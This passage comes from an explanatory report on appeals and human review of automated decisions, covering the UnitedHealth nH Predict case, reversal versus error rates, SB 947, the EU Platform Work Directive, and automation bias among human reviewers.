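UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In the order of 9 March 2026, the court left that question for later but gave the plaintiffs broad access to relevant documents. UnitedHealth must disclose how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also produce records of its internal AI review board's oversight of the tool, and performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommended how much care patients should get. It does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data.

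The staff records could matter more than the tool's code. Potter describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, with staff who missed it at risk of discipline. If the evidence confirms this, a doctor's signature on a refusal would not show that the doctor had decided freely. The court also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but other changes the company made at the time may also have contributed.

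The plaintiffs have since argued, in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that members overpaid because their premiums covered a human review they did not get. UnitedHealth wanted to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add that defence in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) and told the parties to propose new dates for other deadlines.

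The earlier timetable, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class and required the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027, though both dates may move. A patient who needed three more weeks of rehabilitation in 2022 could not have waited that long, so an appeal route has to work much faster than a court.

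### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In September 2026, social media posts described nH Predict as an AI with a 90% error rate. Potter traces the figure to the complaint, which bases it on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

We can infer very little about the error rate from these two numbers. Out of 10,000 refusals, patients would have appealed 20 and won 18, and nobody would know whether the other 9,980 were right. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the error rate could be anything from 0.18%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

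The 90% is a *reversal rate*, the share of challenged decisions that reviewers change. It would equal the error rate only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone refused, and they rarely are. People with strong evidence are more likely to appeal than people with weak cases, which pushes the reversal rate above the error rate. But some of the worst mistakes are never appealed, because the people affected cannot recognise them or are too ill to appeal.

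KFF reports that in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. For medical equipment such as artificial limbs, they appealed only 1.5% of refusals but won 63.9%. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed over equipment. But among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest share of refusals appealed, at 1.6%, and the lowest share of appeals won, at 51%. Because the relationship between the two rates varies, no standard correction can turn the share of appeals won into the share of refusals that were wrong.

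A company can estimate its error rate if it also checks some refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims. Customers appeal 200 and reviewers reverse 80, a reversal rate of 40%. The insurer then picks 300 of the 9,800 unappealed refusals at random, has them reviewed to the same standard, and finds that 15, or 5%, were wrong.

| | Refusals | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
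| Appealed | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Not appealed | 9,800 | About 490, estimated from the sample | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | About 570 | 5.7% |

If 5% of the 9,800 unappealed refusals are wrong, that is about 490 errors on top of the 80 already found. The true error rate is then about 5.7%, and the appeals caught only 80 of about 570 errors, or 14%. An executive who took the 40% reversal rate as the error rate would think the system much worse than it is, while counting only the 80 reversals would give an error rate of 0.8% and miss most of the harm.

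With 15 errors in a sample of 300, the share of wrong decisions among unappealed refusals could plausibly be from about 3% to 8%. The overall error rate would then be roughly 4% to 9%, and appeals would have caught about 9% to 21% of the errors. These ranges are still narrow enough to show that most errors go unappealed.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers get the answers right, which is harder for the sampled refusals than for the appeals. Customers who appeal send evidence, but the files of those who don't contain only what the company already had. If the parcel company sampled refusals after the flood without asking the customers what happened, its reviewers would see "delivery attempted" and mark the refusals as correct. The company should ask the customers in its sample for their side, or the check will miss errors that only a customer can reveal.

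Reversals can also overstate how often the first decision was wrong. KFF notes that insurers may refuse a treatment because the request lacked a document, then approve it on appeal once they have the document. The refusal may have been reasonable on the evidence available, although the patient still waited for care she was entitled to. Companies also pay some claims out of goodwill. Reviewers should record why they changed a decision, with separate codes for at least wrong decisions, new evidence and goodwill.

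For the same reasons, setting a target for the reversal rate would be a mistake. Suppose the insurer makes its appeal form easier to find, and appeals rise from 200 to 600. The new appellants have weaker cases on average, and reviewers reverse 150 decisions in total. The reversal rate falls from 40% to 25%, although the AI system is as accurate as before and appeals now catch about 26% of the errors. The insurer could lower the rate just as much by telling its reviewers to reject more appeals.

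### How appeal routes fail

Organisations often resist challenges to their AI systems. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 real disputes, using news reports, official statements, regulators' findings and court documents. In these disputes, organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, defended the algorithm, restricted people's ability to challenge it, avoided scrutiny, and delayed or made tactical concessions. The study selected well-documented, high-impact cases, including lawsuits and public protests, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary refund appeal meets such resistance. But organisations can also build quieter versions of several of these tactics into the design of an appeal form.

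The simplest way to suppress appeals is to make them hard to start. A company can put the link at the bottom of a help page, require a login that a suspended customer no longer has, or send people to a chat assistant that keeps offering help articles. Some companies do this on purpose, and others do it by accident when they redesign a website. Either way, managers may see the fall in appeals as good news. A company can test its appeal route by asking people who don't work on the system to submit an appeal starting from a real refusal message, and by counting how many customers open the form but never finish it.

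A customer who gets only vague reasons for a refused claim may give up or send documents about the wrong issue. The ICO warns that unclear information can also lead people to use their rights unnecessarily, which takes up the company's time. Abiri distinguishes between opacity caused by a system's complexity and opacity caused by withholding its details as trade secrets. A company should work out which kind it faces, because better records and explanations can reduce the first, but only disclosing more will reduce the second.

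Some routes send an appeal back to the system that made the decision. If the parcel company ran each appeal through its refund model again, the model would read the same misleading code and usually return the same answer. A model from another supplier would do no better with the same bad record. Software can still help by sorting appeals, finding the van's location or immediately paying claims that are obviously valid. A customer who asked for human review loses little if software grants her full claim within a minute, but a second refusal by software would defeat the purpose of her appeal.

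An appeal can also succeed too late to help. A refund for a missing birthday present is still useful a month later, but resending medicine may not be. Lokken's insurer stopped paying after about 19 days, so a month-long appeal would have lasted longer than the care the insurer had already covered. A legal deadline is only an outer limit, and the company should plan to decide while the remedy is still useful. If it can't, it can keep the service going during the review, or send a replacement first and settle payment afterwards. It would lose some money on invalid claims, so this makes most sense where waiting could do serious harm.

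Even a successful challenge may not change what the organisation does next. Pi and colleagues found that successes were often partial or reversible, and they advise people who contest AI systems to treat implementation as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. In a single appeal, a reviewer may approve a refund that then sits in a payment queue because the system still lists the claim as refused. The company should close an appeal only when the customer has received the remedy.

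### Reviewing refusals that nobody appeals

Even a perfect appeal form would miss customers who don't notice a mistake or don't have the energy to pursue it. A company can reach them only by reviewing some refusals without waiting for an appeal.

In Medicare Advantage, a case already goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its refusal on appeal. The other two programmes in the table have no automatic outside medical review, and their insurers reverse a smaller share of refusals. KFF reports that the US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may encourage Medicare Advantage insurers to examine appeals more carefully the first time. This is plausible, but the programmes also differ in their patients and in the treatments that need approval, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from automatic review.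 The patient also still has to make the first appeal, so automatic review doesn't reach the 88.5% of refusals in 2024 that nobody appealed.

A company that wants to help those people has to decide which refusals to reopen. A random sample gives the best estimate of the error rate but finds few of the individual victims. In the insurer's example, reviewers examined 300 files to find 15 errors, and about 475 other customers with wrong refusals still got nothing.

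The company will find more errors per hour if it starts from appeals that have succeeded. When a reviewer reverses a decision because of a bad record or a faulty rule, someone should search for every other refusal with the same cause. After the flood, the parcel company paid 14 of the 15 customers who challenged their refusals. It could have looked up the other 165 refusals from the same vans and days. Reviewing them at five minutes each would have taken less than 14 hours. The company might even have paid them all without a review, since the staff time could cost more than the few refunds a review would have refused.

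Severe consequences are another good reason to review a decision without waiting for an appeal. A health insurer could have a doctor examine every proposed refusal that would end a patient's care within days, because a very sick patient may be unable to appeal in time. If the doctor examines it properly, the refusal may no longer be solely automated. Even if the insurer reviews a refusal unprompted after it takes effect, as in a spot check, the patient still has the right to request a review.

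A company can look for wrong refusals without waiting for complaints. It can review the most harmful refusals before issuing them, search for others like those it has reversed, and check a small random sample to find out what both methods miss. Reviewing every refusal could remove much of the saving that led the company to automate, and a tired reviewer who faces thousands of mostly correct refusals may start confirming them without looking.

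## Running an appeal route for workers

Workers usually depend more than customers on the company they are appealing to. A customer who is refused a refund can use another company next time, but a delivery driver who loses his shifts has to get them back from the company that cut them, and if he wins he will go on working there. The company also holds most of the evidence, such as the record of where his van was and the rule that flagged him for missed deliveries. He depends on it for his pay, so he may run out of money before he gets an answer. It can also punish him for appealing in ways that are hard to prove, for example by giving him worse rounds.

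An online form is not enough. An employer should also give a suspended driver the evidence without waiting for him to ask, keep paying him during the review, and check afterwards that nobody has retaliated against him for appealing. Workers have one advantage over customers because they know each other. Drivers who compare their suspensions, among themselves or through a union, can find a fault that none of them could have proved alone.

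### The Uber and Ola judgments

Companies sometimes claim that a human reviews decisions when that person does very little. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers from the UK and Portugal had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, with support from a British union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union.

Uber closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company argued that the software only picked out suspicious activity, and that specialists on a risk team then investigated and made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the specialists had, and the court was not satisfied that their part amounted to much more than a "purely symbolic act". The team worked in Kraków, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before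 they lost their accounts. The court treated the decisions as solely automated, so Uber had to explain the factors behind them.

The Ola case was more about scores and pay than dismissal. Ola's software gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile, and the court ordered the company to explain how it used them. Both companies argued that such explanations would expose trade secrets, but the court found their reliance on trade secrets disproportionate to the harm that unexplained decisions did to drivers.

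Uber may well have had capable people on its risk team, but it lost because it didn't prove what they had done, and only Uber could have proved it. An employer that wants to rely on human review should record who examined the case, what they looked at and what the worker told them.

The judgments also show how slowly workers get results in court. The drivers started their case in 2020, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because the company still had not disclosed enough information.

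### California's SB 947

California has added a duty of human review to its employment law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and it will apply from 1 July 2027. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, helps or replaces human judgement, and materially affects people. The parcel company's flagging system meets this definition.

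An employer may not rely *solely* on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies *primarily* on the system's output must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.

The employer must also send the employee a separate notice in plain language when it tells them about the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. It must name a human contact and mention both the ban on retaliation and the employee's right to a description of their own data that the system used.

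A serious weakness of these rules is that they let the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. After the flood, the depot manager could have opened the delivery records of a driver on loan, which accurately showed missed deliveries, and confirmed the flag. The company could then have sent a truthful notice that a human had corroborated the system's output, and the driver would still have been at home without work because of a closed bridge. The law lists better evidence, including personnel files, witness interviews and managers' evaluations, but does not require the reviewer to use any of it.

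The driver might not learn much from his data either if he receives only a "meaningful, objective description" of it. He could learn from the description that the system counted 11 missed deliveries on Monday, but he would need a copy of the records to get the 11 addresses and see that they were all across the river.

SB 947 gives a dismissed worker nobody to appeal to. They can ring the employer's contact for more information, but the employer has no duty to reconsider. They can't sue under this law, because only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so a company that broke the rule in 20 dismissals might pay $10,000, which many employers could treat as a running cost. The officials can also ask a court for an injunction and punitive damages, which are a bigger threat to an employer if the officials have the time and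 staff to pursue them.

The rule on burden of proof is much better for workers. In a case about the human review rules, once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This solves a problem the Amsterdam drivers faced. However, the law does not define "primarily". An employer who believes its managers make the real decisions will not send a notice, so an employee may never find out that a system was used.

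California's privacy rules, which apply separately to larger businesses, require an opt-out or an appeal only where no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. An employer that carries out SB 947's review thoroughly may therefore owe the employee no appeal under either set of rules.

### What California's legislators took out

SB 947 is the second attempt at this law. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025. The vetoed version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) had several provisions that SB 947 lacks. It covered independent contractors as well as employees. It would have required employers to tell workers about a system 30 days before first using it, keep a list of all their systems and tell job applicants about the ones used in hiring. It would have barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input for decisions about workers.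 It would also have let workers request a copy of the last 12 months of the data behind a disciplinary decision.

California legislators removed the right to appeal from the bill before they passed it in September 2025, and the bill was later vetoed. The July draft would have given a worker 30 days to appeal against discipline or dismissal. The employer would have had to appoint a reviewer who had played no part in the original decision and had the authority to overturn it, and to explain the result in writing within 14 business days. If the worker won, the employer would have had 21 business days to give back the job at the same pay and hours, or to erase the disciplinary record.

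SB 947 was weakened in a similar way. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version let workers sue for damages and get a copy of their data. Later versions removed the right to sue, replaced the copy with a description and changed "worker" to "employee".

| | SB 7, July 2025 draft | SB 7, as vetoed | SB 947, as signed | EU Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
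| Who is covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees | People working through platforms, employed or not |
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by the first working day |
| What the human does | Investigates independently | Reviews the output and any other relevant information | Corroborates the output, if need be from the same data | Takes the decision |
| Appeal | Answer within 14 business days | None | None | Written reply within two weeks |
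| Can the worker sue? | Yes | No | No | Right to impartial dispute resolution and redress |

Employers had objected to the cost and breadth of both bills. In *Veto Request*, state senator Choi (2025) complained that SB 7 covered businesses of every size, low-risk software and decisions in which humans took part. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected to the bill's "sweeping approach". Newsom largely agreed, criticising its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (quoted in National Law Review). According to HR Dive, he also thought the bill might deprive employers of a useful way to reward good workers.

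The objection to breadth has some force against the notices. SB 7's duty to notify covered software that materially affected a worker's hours, tasks or training, so an employer with an ordinary scheduling program might have had to write to all its staff. The objection is weaker against an appeal right, because only people the employer has disciplined or dismissed can appeal. Suppose the parcel company's managers confirm 100 of the 400 flags each month and half of those drivers appeal. If each review takes an hour, the reviews add 50 hours of work a month, which is significant but modest for a company that suspends 100 people a month.

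Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that the chamber also opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The law's remaining duties are light, and a careful employer probably does most of them already. The July 2025 appeal procedure is a better model than the law that passed, and an employer could adopt it voluntarily.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

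The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), applies its rules on algorithmic management to self-employed people, whereas SB 947 leaves out contractors. However, the directive only covers people who work through digital platforms. It will usually apply to an app that matches couriers with customers, but may not apply to a parcel company that employs its own drivers.

Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to suspend, restrict or close an account, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. The platform needs enough staff to oversee its automated systems, with the training and authority to override them. It may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing this, which matters to a manager who rejects a lot of flags when her boss wants fewer missed deliveries. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers,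 involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation and send them the results.

Article 11 sets out what the worker can do:

1. The platform gives written reasons for a suspension, a refusal to pay or a similarly serious decision, at the latest on the day it takes effect.
2. The worker can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the competence and authority to explain the decision.
3. The worker, or a representative acting for them, can ask for a review. The platform must send a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks of receiving the request.
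4. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it can't.

The deadline for correcting a wrongful decision can fall before the deadline for replying to the worker's request for review. The correction is due within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision", which most naturally means the original decision. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, its reply is due by 24 March, but it should have corrected a wrongful suspension by 15 March. National laws may resolve this conflict. Until they do, a platform can avoid the problem by answering within days.

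Other articles deal with the employer's control of evidence and its power to retaliate. Courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. If a worker shows facts suggesting that the platform dismissed her for using her rights, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with $500 in California.

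Most platform workers in the EU can't use these rights yet. A directive generally binds private companies only once a member state has put it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to a Hungarian report on a survey by the news site EUobserver (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law. Unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law, according to EUobserver's own story (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

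The delay affects many people, since about 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

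Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that Germany's upper house of parliament was still asking the government for a draft bill shortly before the deadline. The upper house also suggested making food delivery platforms employ their riders directly, because many work for subcontractors. Riders who work for a subcontractor may find that it can't explain the platform's decisions and that the platform doesn't regard them as its workers. The directive requires states to give them the same protection as riders who work directly for the platform. A company that uses subcontractors should let their riders appeal directly to whoever runs the system.

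### Rules beyond EU platforms

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted a treaty on the same subject on 12 June 2026, the *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (Convention No. 193). It passed by 406 votes to 8, with the United States voting against, according to Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*. Workers must be able to get a written explanation of seriously harmful automated decisions, and a review with appropriate human involvement if a platform withholds their pay or suspends, deactivates or dismisses them. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, so for now it is mostly useful as a model.

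Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* objects that the risks the convention addresses also exist outside platform work, which seems right. A warehouse worker whose employer disciplines her because of a productivity score has much the same problem as a courier with a low rating, but neither the convention nor the directive helps her. In the EU she has to rely on the data protection rules and her country's employment law.

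The Commission may try to fill this gap. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for a Quality Jobs Act for the last quarter of the year, after consultations with unions and employers that covered algorithmic management. A proposal would give the warehouse worker no right of appeal until the European Parliament and the Council adopted it, so employers should follow its progress but can't yet design a procedure around it.

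### Individual rights and collective bargaining

Some labour lawyers doubt that individual rights to data and review can do much for workers. Veena Dubal, an American law professor, studied ride-hailing drivers in California for *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023). She argues that a driver who learns how an app sets his pay still has to accept that pay or stop working. Rights to see and question the data leave the practice in place and leave people with little time or money to police it. Dubal would ban some practices outright, in particular using data about individual workers to pay them different rates for the same work, and would not let workers waive the ban.

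The Uber case partly supports her, since the drivers needed a union's help and more than two years to get an explanation. But the criticism applies better to pay than to wrongful suspensions. An accurate explanation of the pay formula does little for a driver who thinks the formula is unfair. An individual review can help a driver suspended because of a closed bridge, who wants somebody to look at the facts. The company needs both a fair rule and a way to correct mistakes in applying it.

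In *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* (2022), the European labour lawyers Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano put more weight on bargaining. They argue that unions should negotiate over how employers use algorithms to manage people, including what data employers collect and what they do with it. A union can bargain over a rule before the rule harms anyone. For example, it could get the parcel company to stop counting missed deliveries behind a closed road. That would have prevented all 25 flags after the flood, whereas 25 successful appeals would have left the rule unchanged.

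Unions have already won a few clauses of this kind. The national contract between UPS, the American parcel carrier, and the Teamsters union bars the company from dismissing a driver solely on GPS data, except for dishonesty. For other offences, UPS must confirm the violation by direct observation or other corroborating evidence. This is stricter than SB 947, because a manager can't confirm a violation just by rechecking the GPS record. But the dishonesty exception is large. A clause like this might not have protected the Uber drivers, because Uber accused them of fraud.

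The 2021 agreement for Spain's banking sector has a broader clause, which gives bank employees the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated variables, except where the law allows such decisions. Employees who disagree with a decision based only on an algorithm can ask for a person to intervene, but the bank designates who does so, and the clause therefore doesn't provide an independent judge. American union contracts often provide one by letting the union take a disputed dismissal to an outside arbitrator.

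Lawmakers have left room for such agreements. The directive lets national law or collective agreements add more specific protections to its rules on oversight and review. It also requires a platform with more than 250 workers in a country to pay, within reason, for an expert to help the workers' representatives understand a new system. California lets a union contract replace SB 947 if the contract explicitly waives the law, covers pay and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". The law does not define that protection, so a weak union could give up workers' statutory rights for a vague promise.

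Bargaining also doesn't help workers without a union. In 2024, only 5.9% of private-sector workers in the United States belonged to one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most American employers therefore have no union to negotiate with, and an individual appeal may be all their workers get. These employers can still ask a group of drivers to go through the flagging rules with them before turning on the system.

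### One driver, from notice to reply

Three of the drivers the parcel company suspended after the flood never asked for a review. Suppose the company had run a proper appeal route and one of them had used it.

The depot manager confirms the driver's flag at four o'clock on Monday. The company sends the driver a notice that afternoon, before his suspension starts on Tuesday. In it, the company tells him that the system counted 11 missed deliveries between 9.15 and 12.05, and that the manager confirmed the flag. The notice includes the addresses, the codes he entered, his van's route and a number to ring. The company also tells him that a union representative or colleague can act for him, and promises him his average daily pay until he has a reply.

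He reads the list and sees that every address is on the far side of the bridge. On Tuesday morning he rings his union representative, who has already heard from another driver on loan to the same depot. She asks for one review covering all four suspended drivers. He has no photograph of the closed road but doesn't need one, because the company can check its own records, which show his van in a queue near the river and the dispatcher stopping the routing agent at ten o'clock.

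On Wednesday a manager from another depot, who had no part in the suspension, reviews the four cases together. When she rings him to ask why he chose "delivery attempted", he explains that the app had no code for a closed road. She lifts all four suspensions.

The written reply arrives on Thursday. It confirms that the road was closed, says the suspension was wrong and tells him to come back on Friday. It also says the company has removed the 11 deliveries from his weekly total, so they can't trigger another flag.

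Three days' pay for a suspended driver at £120 a day costs the company £360. If 50 suspended drivers appeal each month and each waits three working days, the company pays £18,000 a month. If each appeal takes two weeks (ten working days), as the directive would allow, it pays £60,000. Paying drivers during the review gives the company a good reason to decide quickly. Without that pay, only the driver loses money during the wait. The company can save more by letting drivers keep working until the review is over, where that is safe.

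Some drivers may appeal a suspension they deserve just to get the three days' pay. Reclaiming the money from everyone who loses would discourage this, but it would also discourage honest drivers who aren't sure they can prove their case. It is probably cheaper to allow a few weak appeals and decide them quickly. A driver who loses should get reasons and the name of an arbitrator, tribunal or other outside body that can hear the dispute.

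The company still has to make sure that the driver is not penalised later for appealing. If the routing agent gives better rounds to drivers with high ratings, three days without deliveries must not lower his rating. Three months later, someone outside the depot compares his rounds and earnings with those from before the flood. If they have got worse, the depot manager has to explain why.

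## Making human review able to change the outcome

After the flood, a conscientious depot manager wrongly suspended four drivers. She had the authority to reject any flag, but nothing on her screen connected the drivers with the closed bridge. A reviewer can correct an AI system only if she can find out that it is wrong, which depends largely on the time, information and targets her employer gives her.

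*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls human oversight "fictional" when a reviewer is formally in place but cannot in practice judge independently. According to the paper, a reviewer needs expertise, time, evidence, authority and the organisation's protection. People who hear appeals need the same things as people who check decisions beforehand.

| Condition | What the depot manager needs | How its absence shows |
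|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to reject a flag by herself | She asks her boss before each rejection, or he reverses her |
| Time | Enough minutes per flag to check the facts | She confirms flags within seconds, especially when the queue is long |
| Competence | Knowledge of delivery work and of how the system fails | She can't say what would make a flag wrong |
| Independent evidence | The driver's account and records that did not produce the flag | Her written reasons repeat the flag |
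| Protection from blame | No penalty for a reasonable rejection that turns out badly | She rejects a flag only when the mistake is glaring |

When human review fails, it is often for several reasons at once. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

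To prevent this, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests stating in the reviewer's written task description that they have the power to override the system. It also suggests setting a maximum workload per shift and giving reviewers no other duties during reviews.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the time limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a month, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the reviewers' total available time. When volume grows and staffing doesn't, reviewers have to shorten each review. Similarly, patent examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

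Rushed reviewers also make the system look better, because the company records only the errors they catch. If 40 flags are wrong and reviewers catch 10 instead of 30 because they have less time, managers may conclude that the software has improved.

More time won't help a reviewer who has only the data the system used. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This rule is better than California's SB 947, which lets a manager corroborate a flag with the same data that produced it.

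The company's goals also influence reviewers. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes field experiments that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system, either one designed to reduce bias or one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. Protecting a reviewer from blame won't achieve much if her bonus depends on fewer missed deliveries.

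### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Even sensible reviewers can develop it, because when a system is usually right, most checks find nothing and checking comes to seem a waste of time.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures may not carry over to hospitals, because a real product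 that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose radiologists' trust.

Even trained reviewers can be misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, recruited 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. Both groups got sound advice on the other three cases, so the gap on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained doctors for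 comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Checking the AI's sources can mislead a reviewer too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

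The most worrying cases were those where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong. Doctors who thought none of the citations supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and because the researchers did not assign the citations at random, the questions with persuasive citations may have been harder. Still, a depot manager could make the same mistake. A flag for 11 missed deliveries comes with a log of 11 missed deliveries, which looks like good evidence that the driver did something wrong.

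How many errors people catch also depends on the kind of error. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers dealt correctly with 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The depot manager's four errors were of this harder kind, because the deliveries really had failed and she needed to know why.

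The same experiment casts doubt on two easy remedies. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, though it was only £0.75. Showing people three wrong suggestions at the start did not make them more careful with the next seven. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

The effect is much smaller in some studies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and a wrong one to a correct one 29 times. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them more severe.

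*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. Studies of experts doing their normal work found weak evidence or none. That is encouraging for a depot manager, who is such an expert. But if her company gives her a long queue and three minutes per flag, she has as much reason to hurry as someone paid by the task.

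### Quasi-automation and the moral crumple zone

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner uses the term *quasi-automation* for systems in which a person formally makes the decision but does little more than approve the machine's recommendation. Unlike automation bias, which is a tendency in the reviewer, quasi-automation is a property of the whole arrangement, so a company can create it by setting a short time limit even if its reviewers distrust the software. The UK employers who thought their hiring managers made every decision, and Uber's risk team in Kraków, are likely examples. The EDPS advises deployers to presume that a decision is automated wherever reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

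To find out whether reviewers are rubber-stamping a system's decisions, a company has to know what they do when the system is wrong. Their overall rate of agreement with it is not enough. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. But if a system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will also agree with it 95% of the time.

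A nominal reviewer who misses a mistake may also get the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. Federal investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and it had no adequate way to notice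 when she stopped watching.

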